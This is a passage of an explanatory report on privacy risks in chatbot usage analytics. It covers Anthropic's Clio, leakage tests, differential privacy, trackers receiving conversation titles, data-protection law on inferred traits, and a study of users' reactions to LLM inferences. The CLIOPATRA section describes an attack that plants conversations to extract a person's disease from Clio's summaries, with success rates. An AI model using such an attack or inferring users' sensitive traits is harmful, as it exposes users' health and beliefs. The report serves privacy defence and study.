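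If an analyst uses Clio to group conversations by topic, the Leeds user's question about fasting might go into a group on diet, the message to the aunt into one on family disputes, and the question about early waking into one on sleep. Clio treats each conversation separately, so its output does not show that all three came from one person. This removes the combination that suggested the user was a Muslim under strain. But if the analyst asks for each user's religion, the model guesses it in the first step, and clustering only counts the guesses.

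Minimum group sizes are the only protection in the table that does not depend on a model's judgement. They also have limits, because one person can open several accounts, and the description of a very large group can include a detail from one member's conversation.

According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Clio looks only for broad patterns and never analyses an individual's behaviour. Tamkin and colleagues explain, however, that the company's safety team runs Clio without the minimum group sizes or the privacy audit, and that a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Without that access, the team could not ban a spammer, but users have much less privacy when Clio is used this way.

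### Tests of the protections

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions. The strength of this evidence depends more on the number of descriptions than on the number of conversations. If the groups averaged 100 conversations, there were only about 50 descriptions, and finding no leaks in 50 is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

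*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested a cruder system on 3,000 artificial conversations, many containing planted strings such as invented email addresses. When the summaries quoted example conversations, those for 50 of the 52 groups with planted strings leaked at least one. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings appeared, because each summary quoted very little, so any one person was unlikely to be exposed.

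Mehta then dropped groups of fewer than 25 conversations and deleted text that looked like an email address, phone number or postcode. No planted strings leaked after that, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32. This is weak evidence that the filter works more generally, because Mehta had designed it to recognise the planted strings. It would miss a phrase such as "a nurse in Leeds who is fasting for Ramadan". Clio's summaries describe groups in general terms and are not meant to quote anyone, so the result is mainly a warning to companies that build simpler systems.

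*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) sets a harder test, a deliberate attack on a local copy of Clio to make it reveal which disease a particular person had. The paper assumes that the attacker can add conversations to the data, can read the published descriptions, has a list of possible diseases, and already knows the person's age, gender and one symptom. The experiment used 100 artificial target conversations, each mixed with 1,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection.

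A model that guessed the disease without seeing Clio's output was right for 22% of the targets. With the output, the best version of the attack was right for 39% when the copy of Clio ran on Claude models and 81% when it ran on Qwen, a family of open models. Those figures include lucky guesses. An attacker who answered only when a description named a disease got an answer for 17% of targets with Claude and 65% with Qwen. These answers were almost always right, so the attacker would also know when the attack had worked.

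The attack became much less effective as the number of conversations grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious version got an answer for 26% of the targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The last figure represents only two people, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower.

Annamalai and colleagues ran the privacy audit on 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease to the attacker. The auditing model flagged none of them and gave more than half the best possible score. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender are common information. Both points are true of the text, but whether "a 47-year-old man with lung cancer" identifies someone depends on what the reader already knows, and an auditor cannot judge this from the description alone.

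Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) accepts that someone could plant conversations, but argues that the effort would far outweigh any gain to the attacker. The company publishes a study's dates only afterwards, samples at random from a very large number of conversations, and has staff review every description before sharing it.

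Random sampling is probably the strongest of these defences. If a study samples 250,000 conversations out of 100 million, any one conversation has a 0.25% chance of being included. No attack can extract the target's conversation if it was not sampled.

Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published descriptions and failed. They linked one group to a popular open-source project, but Anthropic did not count this as a breach because it identified no person or organisation. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not test an attacker who plants conversations, and that outside researchers, or people who know them, could learn a study's design in advance. Anthropic's argument is convincing if the attacker is a stranger but weaker if the attacker has inside information, and nobody has published a test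 of the attack on the live system.

### A mathematical guarantee and its cost

Failed attacks cannot rule out a better one. Differential privacy offers a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows or tries, by limiting how much the published result can depend on any one record. A method *M* is differentially private if the following holds for every set of possible results *E* and every two datasets, *x* and *x′*, that differ by one record:

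Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

Suppose *x* includes the Leeds user's question about fasting and *x′* does not. The formula means that any published result is almost as likely without the question as with it. Epsilon (ε) sets how close the two probabilities must be. At an ε of 0.1, including the question can raise the probability of a result by at most about 11%, while at an ε of 1 it can multiply the probability by up to about 2.7. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases that break this limit, often around one in 100,000.

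Ignoring δ, e<sup>ε</sup> is also the most by which the result can multiply someone's odds that the question was in the data. If they initially thought the probability was 2%, the result could raise it to at most about 5% when ε is 1 and about 75% when ε is 5.

The usual way to meet the guarantee is to add random noise to counts. For a simple count with an ε of 1, the noise changes the result by about one conversation on average. That makes no practical difference to a total of 5,000, but it hides whether a rare topic came up once or not at all.

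*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to a system like Clio. Urania groups the conversations with a differentially private clustering algorithm, adds noise to the size of each group and drops the small ones. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes each group's summary using only the most frequent keywords. Because this model is never given the conversations, the privacy guarantee holds whatever it writes.

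Each step uses up some of the total ε. Liu and colleagues compared the topics in Urania's summaries with those from a simplified version of Clio, using a score on which 1 would be a perfect match.

| Liu and colleagues' name for the setting | Total ε, adding up the steps | Topic match |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | Unlimited | 0.91 |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 0.72 |
| Low privacy | 14 | 0.46 |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 0.27 |
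| High privacy | 5 | 0.08 |

At an ε of 17, the formal limit on the likelihood ratio is about 24 million, too high to guarantee much privacy. At an ε of 5, the limit is about 148, but most of the topics have disappeared. The number of groups falls from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to their clustering algorithm and think a better one might preserve more. Small groups are likely to lose the most, so a private report might omit the minorities whose needs a company knows least about.

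Liu and colleagues also had a language model compare the two systems' summaries, and it preferred Urania's between 62% and 70% of the time. But both sets scored below 1.4 out of 5 when the model rated them separately, so the preference doesn't show that Urania's summaries were good.

Urania's privacy guarantee covers a single conversation, not everything a person has typed. If someone has 20 conversations about the same illness, an ε of 1 for each weakens to an ε of 20 for all of them together.

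But even weak noise can make an attack less reliable. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania with an ε of 25, a setting they consider inadequate in theory. With Claude models, the share of the cautious attacker's answers that were correct fell from 100% to 48%. The noise sometimes added an unrelated disease to a summary, so the attacker could no longer tell which answers to trust.

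### What a true total still reveals

Differential privacy limits what others can learn from a user's own data, but it does not stop them from applying what they learn from everyone else's. If a company reports that 85% of the people who ask how to get through a long fast at work are Muslim, a manager who knows that the Leeds user asked this question can guess with 85% confidence that the user is Muslim. The figure would be the same if the Leeds user had never opened an account, so protecting that user's records would not have prevented the guess.

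Accurate statistics can also correct a stereotype. A manager who assumed that only Muslims ask about fasting would learn that 15% of the people who ask are not Muslim.

Anthropic deliberately excludes this kind of inference from its threat model, which sets out the privacy risks it tries to prevent. It argues that the research is meant to find group patterns, for example that some Claude users are job hunting. It says a pattern becomes a privacy harm when the group is so small that membership exposes individuals, and that the company should consider other harms to groups when deciding whether to approve a study.

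Publishing usage totals is reasonable for a topic like job hunting, but a report that speakers of a particular language often ask how to leave their religion could bring suspicion on even a large community. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that totals could reveal sensitive information about a community without identifying any of its members.

### How labelling errors distort totals

Totals can also be wrong. When a trait is rare, a model's individual mistakes usually do not cancel out, even across a million users, because false positives far outnumber misses, as in the crisis-detection example.

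Suppose a system labels a million users. It finds 80% of the people with a trait and wrongly labels 1% of everyone else.

| True share with the trait | Correctly labelled | Wrongly labelled | Share the system reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,000 | 9,950 | 1.4% |
| 5% | 40,000 | 9,500 | 5.0% |
| 30% | 240,000 | 7,000 | 24.7% |

The system nearly triples the reported share of users with the rare trait and understates the share with the common one. Its figure for the middle row is almost right only because the two kinds of error roughly cancel out. The system also understates changes over time. If the rare trait doubled from 0.5% to 1% of users, the reported share would rise only from 1.4% to 1.8%.

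An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the total:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For the first row, this gives (1.395% − 1%) / (80% − 1%), or 0.5%. But the false-positive rate is hard to measure precisely enough. If it could be anywhere between 0.8% and 1.2%, the corrected share could be from about 0.25% to 0.75%. Measuring the rate even that precisely would take about 9,500 users known not to have the trait.

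Errors can also affect some groups more than others. In the donated ChatGPT histories, Llama mistook more women for men than men for women, so a usage report based on its labels would put women at about a quarter of the group when they were about a third.

Labels for mood or religion are especially risky, because many conversations contain no evidence of either. In guidance to its research partners, Anthropic warns that Claude will answer any question about a conversation. In its example, an analyst asks about users' attitudes to running, and Claude infers that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. If analysts ask for a problem in each conversation and do not allow "no issues" as an answer, the totals will make problems look far too common.

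In 2024, Anthropic tested how well Clio sorts conversations by topic. Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations to the right broad topic, and human reviewers who checked groups of real conversations found that about 3% did not clearly belong in their group. Anthropic warns that it did not validate questions about users' emotional states in the original paper, so these figures cannot support the Oxford group's results about how people felt.

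Protecting privacy also makes errors harder to find, since the researchers cannot read the conversations behind a strange result. Anthropic had its partners test their questions on WildChat first, where they could check the labels. Some questions that worked there still produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's users, who ask for different things. Anthropic also removed all results for one question from the Oxford study because it suspected poor wording had made them misleading.

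The groups also differ between runs on the same data, and a conversation about several topics goes into only one. Anthropic therefore advises against using group size to measure how common something is.

### Releasing the logs themselves

Some research needs conversations rather than totals. WildChat contains a million of them, from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access to a chatbot. Its creators used software to redact names and similar details before releasing it. *Chatbot Confessions*, by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, cites later work that found many private disclosures still in the text. According to Annamalai and colleagues, several sensitive conversations have since disappeared from the dataset, but deleting them does not remove them from copies that people have already downloaded.

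Mollaeefar and colleagues analysed 100,342 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini had shared through public links. Search engines had indexed the links, which many users probably did not expect. Using a language model, the researchers found disclosures that posed a privacy risk in 8% of the conversations, mostly names, other identifiers and locations. The method's results matched expert reviewers' judgements 77.5% of the time, so the 8% is a rough figure.

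The study did not count religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, because people seldom state them directly and judging what a conversation implies is subjective. This is sensible for a count of disclosures, but it leaves out most of what someone could infer from the logs. Redaction also misses what can be inferred, as Zaman and Garimella's results from filtered messages illustrate.

### Conversation titles sent to trackers

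Information from conversations also leaves chatbot companies through trackers, pieces of code from companies such as Google and Meta that measure visits and the results of advertising. Most commercial websites include them. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested 42 chatbot services in May 2026 and recorded what their websites sent to trackers.

| Type of service | Tested | Sent conversation titles | Sent users' exact words |
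|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 25 | 13 | 4 |
| Education, health or law | 17 | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 42 | 21 | 9 |

The usual cause is that trackers routinely report the title of the page a visitor is on, which on a shop's website might be "Men's Running Shoes". Many chatbots give each conversation its own page and have a model write a title that summarises the user's question. The Leeds user's title might be "Avoiding headaches while fasting at work". The tracker then receives something like the output of Clio's first step, but without Clio's instruction to leave out private information or its minimum group size.

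Trackers often receive information that can identify the user along with the conversation data. Of the 21 services that sent conversation titles, 19 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, sometimes in scrambled form. In 15 cases, the same company received both the address and the conversation title or text. Health chatbots sent the exact words of messages, including a test message that began "I've been feeling really anxious and having trouble sleeping lately".

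Some trackers collect more than titles. On two services, a Microsoft tool that records how people use a page captured the user's question from the text box before the chatbot had created a title. Another service put the question in the web address, where any tracker on the page could read it.

Jazlan and Vekaria (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, found that 17 of 20 popular chatbots shared some information with outside companies, and that three shared text from the conversation itself. Fifteen shared the conversation's web address or identifier, which can be as bad as sharing the text. IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* found that anyone with the link could open some conversations on Grok and Perplexity, and that both services sent such links to trackers.

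Bekos and colleagues ran their tests from the eastern United States with free accounts, and they accepted all cookies. Users who refuse cookies or live elsewhere may be better protected. The audit shows what the tracking companies received, but not whether they used it to build profiles. Several of the services' privacy policies said they did not share data for targeted advertising, and Bekos and colleagues suspect that some of the companies running the services had not realised what the trackers were collecting.

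The problem is at least easy to fix. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers involved during the study, and TheLawGPT, a legal service, changed its settings after the researchers contacted it. Six other services acknowledged the warning or passed it on to the relevant team.

### Practical rules for usage analytics

The most reliable protection is not to extract the trait. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot gives good advice about fasting can group conversations by topic without labelling anyone as Muslim. Similarly, Clio does not support analysis by geography.

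Sometimes a company has a good reason to count a sensitive trait, for example to learn how many users show signs of suicidal planning. It should use fixed categories that include "not enough evidence", so that the model can abstain, and measure the model's errors on people whose answers it already knows. Volunteers can provide those answers by donating their histories and completing a survey, which avoids having staff read strangers' conversations. The company should publish a corrected range alongside the error rates. In the invented example, the corrected range of 0.25% to 0.75% contains the true rate, and the uncorrected figure of 1.4% is too high.

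Who can see the data matters as much as how it is analysed. A table of users' presumed religions is dangerous even if half the entries are wrong, so a company should let very few people see the individual labels and delete them once it has the totals. Published summaries should not quote users, and minimum group sizes should be large. Anthropic plans to raise its own minimums substantially.

Anonymising logs does not help if the website sends each conversation's title to an advertising company. Chatbot companies can keep trackers off the pages where people type. If they don't, they can still give every conversation page the same title, such as "Chat", though this will not stop a tracker that reads the text box.

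## What data protection law says about inferred traits

A company that labels users by religion also takes on legal duties. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main privacy law, gives extra protection to "special categories" of data: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used for identification, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include age, gender or income.

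Article 9 bans collecting, storing or using special-category data unless an exception applies. For a chatbot, the most relevant exception is the user's explicit consent. Companies often justify processing other personal data by pointing to a contract or a "legitimate interest", but neither is enough for special-category data.

The article covers data "revealing" beliefs and data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. It does not specify whether this includes guesses, or whether a guess must be correct to count. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) has answered both questions in three rulings.

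### A partner's name, a website visit and a pharmacy order

The CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20, concerned a man in Lithuania who had not filed a declaration of private interests. National law required an ethics commission to publish most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. Readers can often work out a man's sexual orientation from his partner's name, even though a name is not sensitive in itself.

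The Court acknowledged that "concerning" suggests a closer link than "revealing", which might have limited protection for sexual orientation to data that state it directly. It rejected this distinction, partly because the GDPR defines health data as data that "reveal" someone's health. It also reasoned that excluding indirect clues would undermine the law's intended protection. Data that can disclose someone's orientation by "comparison or deduction" therefore fall under Article 9.

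Such a deduction is only probable. *What is in a name?*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, gives Max, Alex and Pat as examples of names that indicate gender with varying reliability. The 2022 ruling did not address wrong deductions.

In July 2023, the CJEU ruled on Meta's tracking of Facebook users in case C-252/21. Meta had been recording users' visits to other websites and linking them to their accounts, and Germany's competition authority had objected. The Court held that a visit can sometimes reveal a sensitive trait even if the visitor types nothing. It also held that the GDPR's general ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company wants to learn the trait.

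The same judgment held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. A chat history with a question about an illness among dozens about spreadsheets could be such a set.

Case C-21/23, decided in October 2024, began when one German pharmacist sued another for selling medicines on Amazon in alleged breach of Article 9. The medicines needed no prescription, so the German court asked whether an order was still health data when the customer might be buying for someone else. The CJEU (2024) held that it was, even if there was only "a certain degree of probability" that the medicine was for the customer. An order for another person could reveal that person's health instead, for example if the parcel went to their address.

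This matters for chatbots because people often ask on someone else's behalf. A company cannot avoid Article 9 by arguing that a question about a drug might be about the user's mother. The ruling also allows countries to let competitors sue over such breaches, so enforcement does not have to depend on users noticing them.

### How weak can a clue be?

The rulings don't set a minimum probability. Barczentewicz complains in *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case Part 2* that the Court gave little guidance on when browsing data become sensitive. Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal scholars, makes a similar point about the word "reveal", since AI can make almost any data relevant.

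Almost any question slightly changes the odds that the user has some trait. If every such change counts, all chat logs are special-category data, and chatbot companies need explicit consent from every user. The pharmacy case doesn't require such a broad reading, because an order links a named person to a medicine with a known use, which is much stronger evidence of a trait than a question about a bus route.

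The legal uncertainty is mostly about the raw questions. Once a system labels an account "probably Muslim", that label is data about religion on any reading of the law, and a crisis detector's flag is likewise data about health. The EU's AI Act also bans certain systems that infer religion or sexual orientation from biometric data such as faces, but the ban does not cover guesses from text.

The Leeds user lives in the UK, which kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU. UK courts may consider CJEU rulings made since the end of 2020 but need not follow them. Under guidance from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, whether an inferred trait counts as special category data depends on how certain the inference is and whether the organisation draws it deliberately.

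### A right to reasonable inferences

Even when the law covers a guess about a user, the user may have little control over it. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argued that data protection law gives people more control over the data they provide than over the conclusions companies draw from it.

Wachter and Mittelstadt relied partly on two earlier CJEU rulings. In 2014 the Court held that applicants for Dutch residence permits had a right to the personal data in their files but not to the officials' legal analysis. In 2017 it accepted that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were personal data, but held that candidates could not use the right to correction to fix wrong answers. Wachter and Mittelstadt concluded that the Court did not see data protection law as a way to check whether an assessment was sound.

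Other data protection rights also offer limited protection against inferences. The right to transfer data to another service covers only data the user has provided, so it excludes inferences. The right to correction is hard to use against a prediction that nobody can verify. Special rules on automated decisions apply only when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects.

Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed requiring companies to justify high-risk inferences in advance. A company would explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why it needs the inference, and how reliable its methods are. The person affected could then challenge the inference. In the invented town, a company that inferred religion from the fasting question alone would have to admit that about half its "Muslim" labels were wrong.

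Three rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have since brought sensitive inferences under Article 9 of the GDPR. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that people can demand an explanation of how such a decision was reached. These last two rulings offer less protection against a chatbot's guess about someone's mood, because such a guess rarely has comparable effects. The GDPR requires impact assessments for high-risk processing, but companies carry these out themselves. Users have no general right to a justification before a company draws an inference.

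The proposal could also lead companies to collect more sensitive data. To show that its guesses about religion are reliable, a company has to compare them with people's actual religion.

### When a chat log is anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Under recital 26, a note that guides the law's interpretation, data is anonymous if no one could identify the person by "means reasonably likely to be used", including by singling them out. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice said that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if it is illegal or would take disproportionate effort.

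Whether a log is personal data depends on whether its author can be identified, so a log that makes its author's religion obvious can still be anonymous. Including the author's email address makes even a log about spreadsheets personal data. Deleting names may not make a log anonymous, because inferred traits can help identify someone. If a log shows that its author is a nurse in Leeds who is fasting and has quarrelled with an aunt, a colleague might recognise them.

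The EU's data protection authorities went further in a non-binding 2014 opinion, which listed inference as one of three risks that anonymisation should address, along with singling people out and linking their records. They were concerned that someone could deduce one attribute from others with significant probability. Taken literally, this test would count against many useful usage statistics. A total based on thousands of users doesn't identify anyone, but a company that applies it to a particular account creates new personal data about that user.

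Whether data are anonymous can also depend on who holds them. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), an EU agency had replaced names with codes in comments it passed to a consultancy. The CJEU held that such data remain personal data for the sender but are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people concerned. A chatbot company that gives researchers coded logs therefore still has duties to its users, even if the researchers cannot identify them.

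### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission considered reversing the Court's approach to inferred traits. A draft of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, leaked in November 2025. Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* explains that the draft would have limited extra protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait. PYMNTS quoted wording that expressly excluded information that someone had to work out by "comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction", a phrase that closely follows the Court's language.

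Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* gives "I am Muslim" as an example of a statement that would have stayed protected under the draft. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a UK research body, described a courier company that tracks its employees' work phones and notices that one employee regularly visits a health clinic. The draft would have let the company keep the inferred illness on file and use it in decisions about promotion.

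The Commission dropped the change from its final proposal. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reported that Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board, was "quite relieved". The board brings together the national regulators.

The proposal did include a new definition of personal data, under which information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, even if another organisation could. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, supports this because it would stop regulators from relying on far-fetched ways of identifying people. Verfassungsblog warned that an organisation unable to identify people could pass on their information without telling them. Companies could then exchange a coded chat history without the GDPR applying, even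 though one of them might later be able to identify the user.

EU member states rejected the new definition on 21 October 2026. Meeting as the Council, their governments agreed to keep the current one and add rules on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes or other substitutes), according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament should settle its position in February. Negotiations between the institutions can then begin. *Ranking* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments on privacy, so the text could still change a good deal. The existing definitions apply in the meantime.

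The Council's text also contains new rules for AI. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that they would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful. Rudl describes them more narrowly, saying they would let companies with a legitimate interest train AI on personal data and give people a right to object. Under current law, a legitimate interest would still not be enough for special-category data. An earlier Council text from May added an exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets incidentally, but according to Barczentewicz, the exception did not cover data collected through users' prompts.

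### Adverts based on sensitive profiles

Explicit consent can permit sensitive profiling under the GDPR, but the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling with special-category data, even if the user consents. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of such data, so the ban should include inferred traits. A platform that targeted adverts at men its system had identified as gay from their likes could break the ban without storing the label "gay".

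The ban applies to services that store users' content and make it available to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces, but exempts most small companies. A stand-alone chatbot may fall outside the ban because its conversations are private. The ban would cover a social network that used conversations with its own chatbot to target adverts in its feed. Separate EU rules ban profiling based on sensitive data for online political adverts.

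The GDPR still limits advertising that the ban doesn't cover. The CJEU's *Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024) concerned Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, who had received Facebook adverts aimed at gay people. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, notes that he had not posted his orientation on his profile, though he had mentioned it at a public event in 2019. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* explains that the Court barred Meta from using all the personal data it held to target adverts without limits on time or type of data. A chatbot company that used years of conversations to target adverts without such limits would face the same objection.

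### Inferences in US law

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so users' rights over inferences depend heavily on where they live. California's main privacy law counts an inference as personal information if a business uses it to build a profile of someone's preferences, attitudes or other characteristics. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that people can ask to see such inferences, even those drawn from public records. They can also ask for corrections. Since 2025, the law has specified that an AI system capable of outputting personal information can contain it.

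California treats data about religion, health and sexual orientation as sensitive but generally lets businesses use it until the user objects. Users have no right to limit that use if the business does not have the purpose of inferring characteristics about people. The CJEU, by contrast, considers the company's purpose irrelevant to whether Article 9 applies.

Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that companies derive from other data, including by machine learning. According to guidance from the state's attorney general, a pregnancy score calculated from someone's toiletry purchases is health data, though the record of those purchases is not. The CJEU's approach might protect the purchase record too, if it were revealing enough. Nevada has a similar law, but only Washington's lets individuals sue.

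Colorado's privacy rules have a category called "sensitive data inferences", which includes guesses about religion, health and sexual orientation. Companies usually need consent to use these inferences. A narrow exception covers guesses that serve an obvious purpose, are never shared, and are deleted within 24 hours. An assistant that guessed a user's religion for one reply and then discarded the guess might qualify.

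Utah took a different approach in a 2025 law on mental-health chatbots. With some exceptions, operators may not sell or share users' messages or use them to target adverts. The law protects the messages themselves, so nobody has to decide whether they reveal an illness.

### A wrong note: "probably Muslim"

Suppose an assistant stores the note "probably Muslim" about the dinner host from the earlier example. The host is not Muslim and asked about fasting hours and halal recipes only for a guest.

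| Where the host lives | Is the note sensitive data? | What must the company do? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, even though it is wrong | Get explicit consent or meet another exception before storing it |
| UK | Probably, because the assistant made the guess deliberately | The same, if the note counts as sensitive |
| California | Probably; it is at least personal information if it forms part of a profile | Disclose it on request, and limit its use if that right applies |
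| Colorado | Yes, if the company uses it to indicate the host's religion | Get consent, unless the narrow exception applies |
| Washington | Not under the health-data law, which does not cover religion | Nothing under that law |

In the EU, switching on a general memory feature may not count as explicit consent. The pharmacy ruling describes consent as agreement to particular uses of data that the company has explained accurately and clearly, and few people who switch on memory expect it to record their religion.

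The host can ask the company for a copy of the note and for a correction. The company might reply that "probably Muslim" is a fair estimate, because about 53% of the people in the invented town who ask both questions are Muslim. The host can instead ask for deletion. If the company had no valid consent or other exception, it must delete the note even if the estimate was reasonable.

The host has less control if the assistant stores nothing and only assumes the host is Muslim while writing a reply. This probably still counts as processing personal data, but there is no note for the host to see, correct or delete.

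## How users react, and how an assistant should act on a guess

Users seldom see what an assistant has guessed about them, so researchers have to generate guesses themselves to study how users react. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable*, published in May 2026, introduced the Reflective Layer, a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT history and lists what a language model could infer from it.

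The model first extracts facts from the user's messages, then combines related facts into guesses that go beyond them, giving each guess a confidence score and a sensitivity score. In the paper's example, a user asks for help with a sick-leave note to her manager, mentions that she has a fever again and offers to finish some client work that evening. The tool infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel under pressure to work while ill.

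Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States spent about 15 minutes exploring the guesses drawn from their own chats, then each rated twelve. Each participant chose one guess from each of six categories, such as relationships and goals, and the tool added the most sensitive remaining guess from each category. One participant had only eleven to rate, so the study covers 215 guesses.

Participants were mostly curious. Their average comfort with the guesses was 4.0 out of 5. On a mood questionnaire, they scored 4.3 for "interested" but only 1.7 for both "upset" and "afraid". One compared the experience to reading a journal. But 14 of the 18 participants gave at least one guess a comfort rating of 1 or 2. A guess about one woman's perseverance under strain shook her and brought back memories of caring for someone while taking a demanding course.

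The sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI. The participants had also agreed to load their chat histories into a stranger's software, which the most worried users would probably refuse to do. The guesses came from the researchers' tool, so they may differ from ChatGPT's. Someone who found the same list of guesses by accident might be less curious and more alarmed.

### What made a guess unwelcome

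Participants rated 166 of the 215 guesses as accurate and were uncomfortable with 15 of these (9%). They rated about 34 as inaccurate and were uncomfortable with 22 of those (roughly 65%). Wrong guesses therefore seem to bother people much more often than correct ones, although people may also be quicker to call a guess wrong if they dislike it.

Many of the inaccurate guesses came from treating everything in a chat as a statement about the user. One participant had pasted in a job advert, and the tool took a detail from it as a fact about the applicant. Another had brainstormed for a class called "acting for business", and the tool inferred an interest in acting. A third objected that the tool had inferred a lasting habit from a single request.

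The accurate but uncomfortable guesses tended to be about emotional subjects, unpublished research or aspects of identity that could expose someone to discrimination. One participant felt a guess about legal records and gender identity was a small violation, given the political climate.

Surprise made an intrusive guess much worse.

| How participants rated the guess | Number of guesses | Average comfort (out of 5) |
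|---|---|---|
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Neither | 82 | 4.82 |

When one woman read that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She did not dispute the guess, but she had not expected her earlier conversations to reveal it. Showing people the messages a guess is based on might reduce this shock, though it would not make the guess less intrusive.

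Participants also objected to 23 accurate guesses because they saw little use in the system knowing that information. One agreed with a description of her planning habits but could not see why ChatGPT would need it. In general, people were more comfortable with guesses they found useful (correlation of 0.61).

### Who uses the guess, and for what

The largest differences in comfort depended on who would use the guess.

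| Who uses the guess, and why | All guesses | Guesses about interests | Guesses about relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve later conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers, to target adverts | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Other companies' tools, to act on the user's behalf | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, helps explain this pattern. It holds that passing on information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting in which the information was first shared. Those norms depend on the kind of information, who receives it and on what terms. A patient who shows a doctor a rash expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not the patient's employer. Even if the doctor told both the same thing, only telling the employer would violate the patient's privacy.

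Several participants reasoned this way. One said they were still comfortable with the platform using the guesses because they had knowingly traded some privacy for help with emails, a trade that didn't involve advertisers.

Inference makes the theory harder to apply, because a user who never mentioned a trait has not shared it on any terms. The Leeds user asked about headaches to get advice about them. If the assistant guesses that the user may be keeping Ramadan and mentions the meal before dawn, it is using the guess for that purpose. Saving the guess for next year, or using it to choose adverts, serves a different purpose.

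The ratings have two weaknesses as a guide to policy. The study paired each recipient with its own use of the information, so it can't separate dislike of advertisers from dislike of advertising. One participant minded adverts less than an assistant that changed how it talked to them. The study also treats the platform and advertisers as separate, whereas OpenAI chooses ChatGPT's adverts itself and doesn't give advertisers the chats. It is unclear whether people would rate that arrangement closer to 3.75 or to 2.58.

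### Whether people can see a guess coming

People can meaningfully consent to an inference only if they have some idea of what a model could infer. In June and July 2025, Wang and colleagues tested how well 240 US adults could judge this, in a study called *Beyond PII*. Each participant read four short comments from a set of 32 written by a language model, and rated how likely it was that an AI system could infer each of eight attributes, including age, occupation and relationship status. The researchers chose comments that each revealed only one of the eight.

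Participants got a point if they rated the revealed attribute "likely" or "very likely". They earned the point 48% of the time, compared with the 40% expected from picking at random among the five ratings. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Frequent chatbot users did no better than the rest.

This score is lenient, because a participant who answered "likely" to everything would get full marks. A stricter score gave half the marks for spotting the revealed attribute and half for ruling out the other seven. Participants averaged 0.58 on it, compared with 0.40 for random answers. But answering "unlikely" every time would have scored 0.50, so neither score shows much skill.

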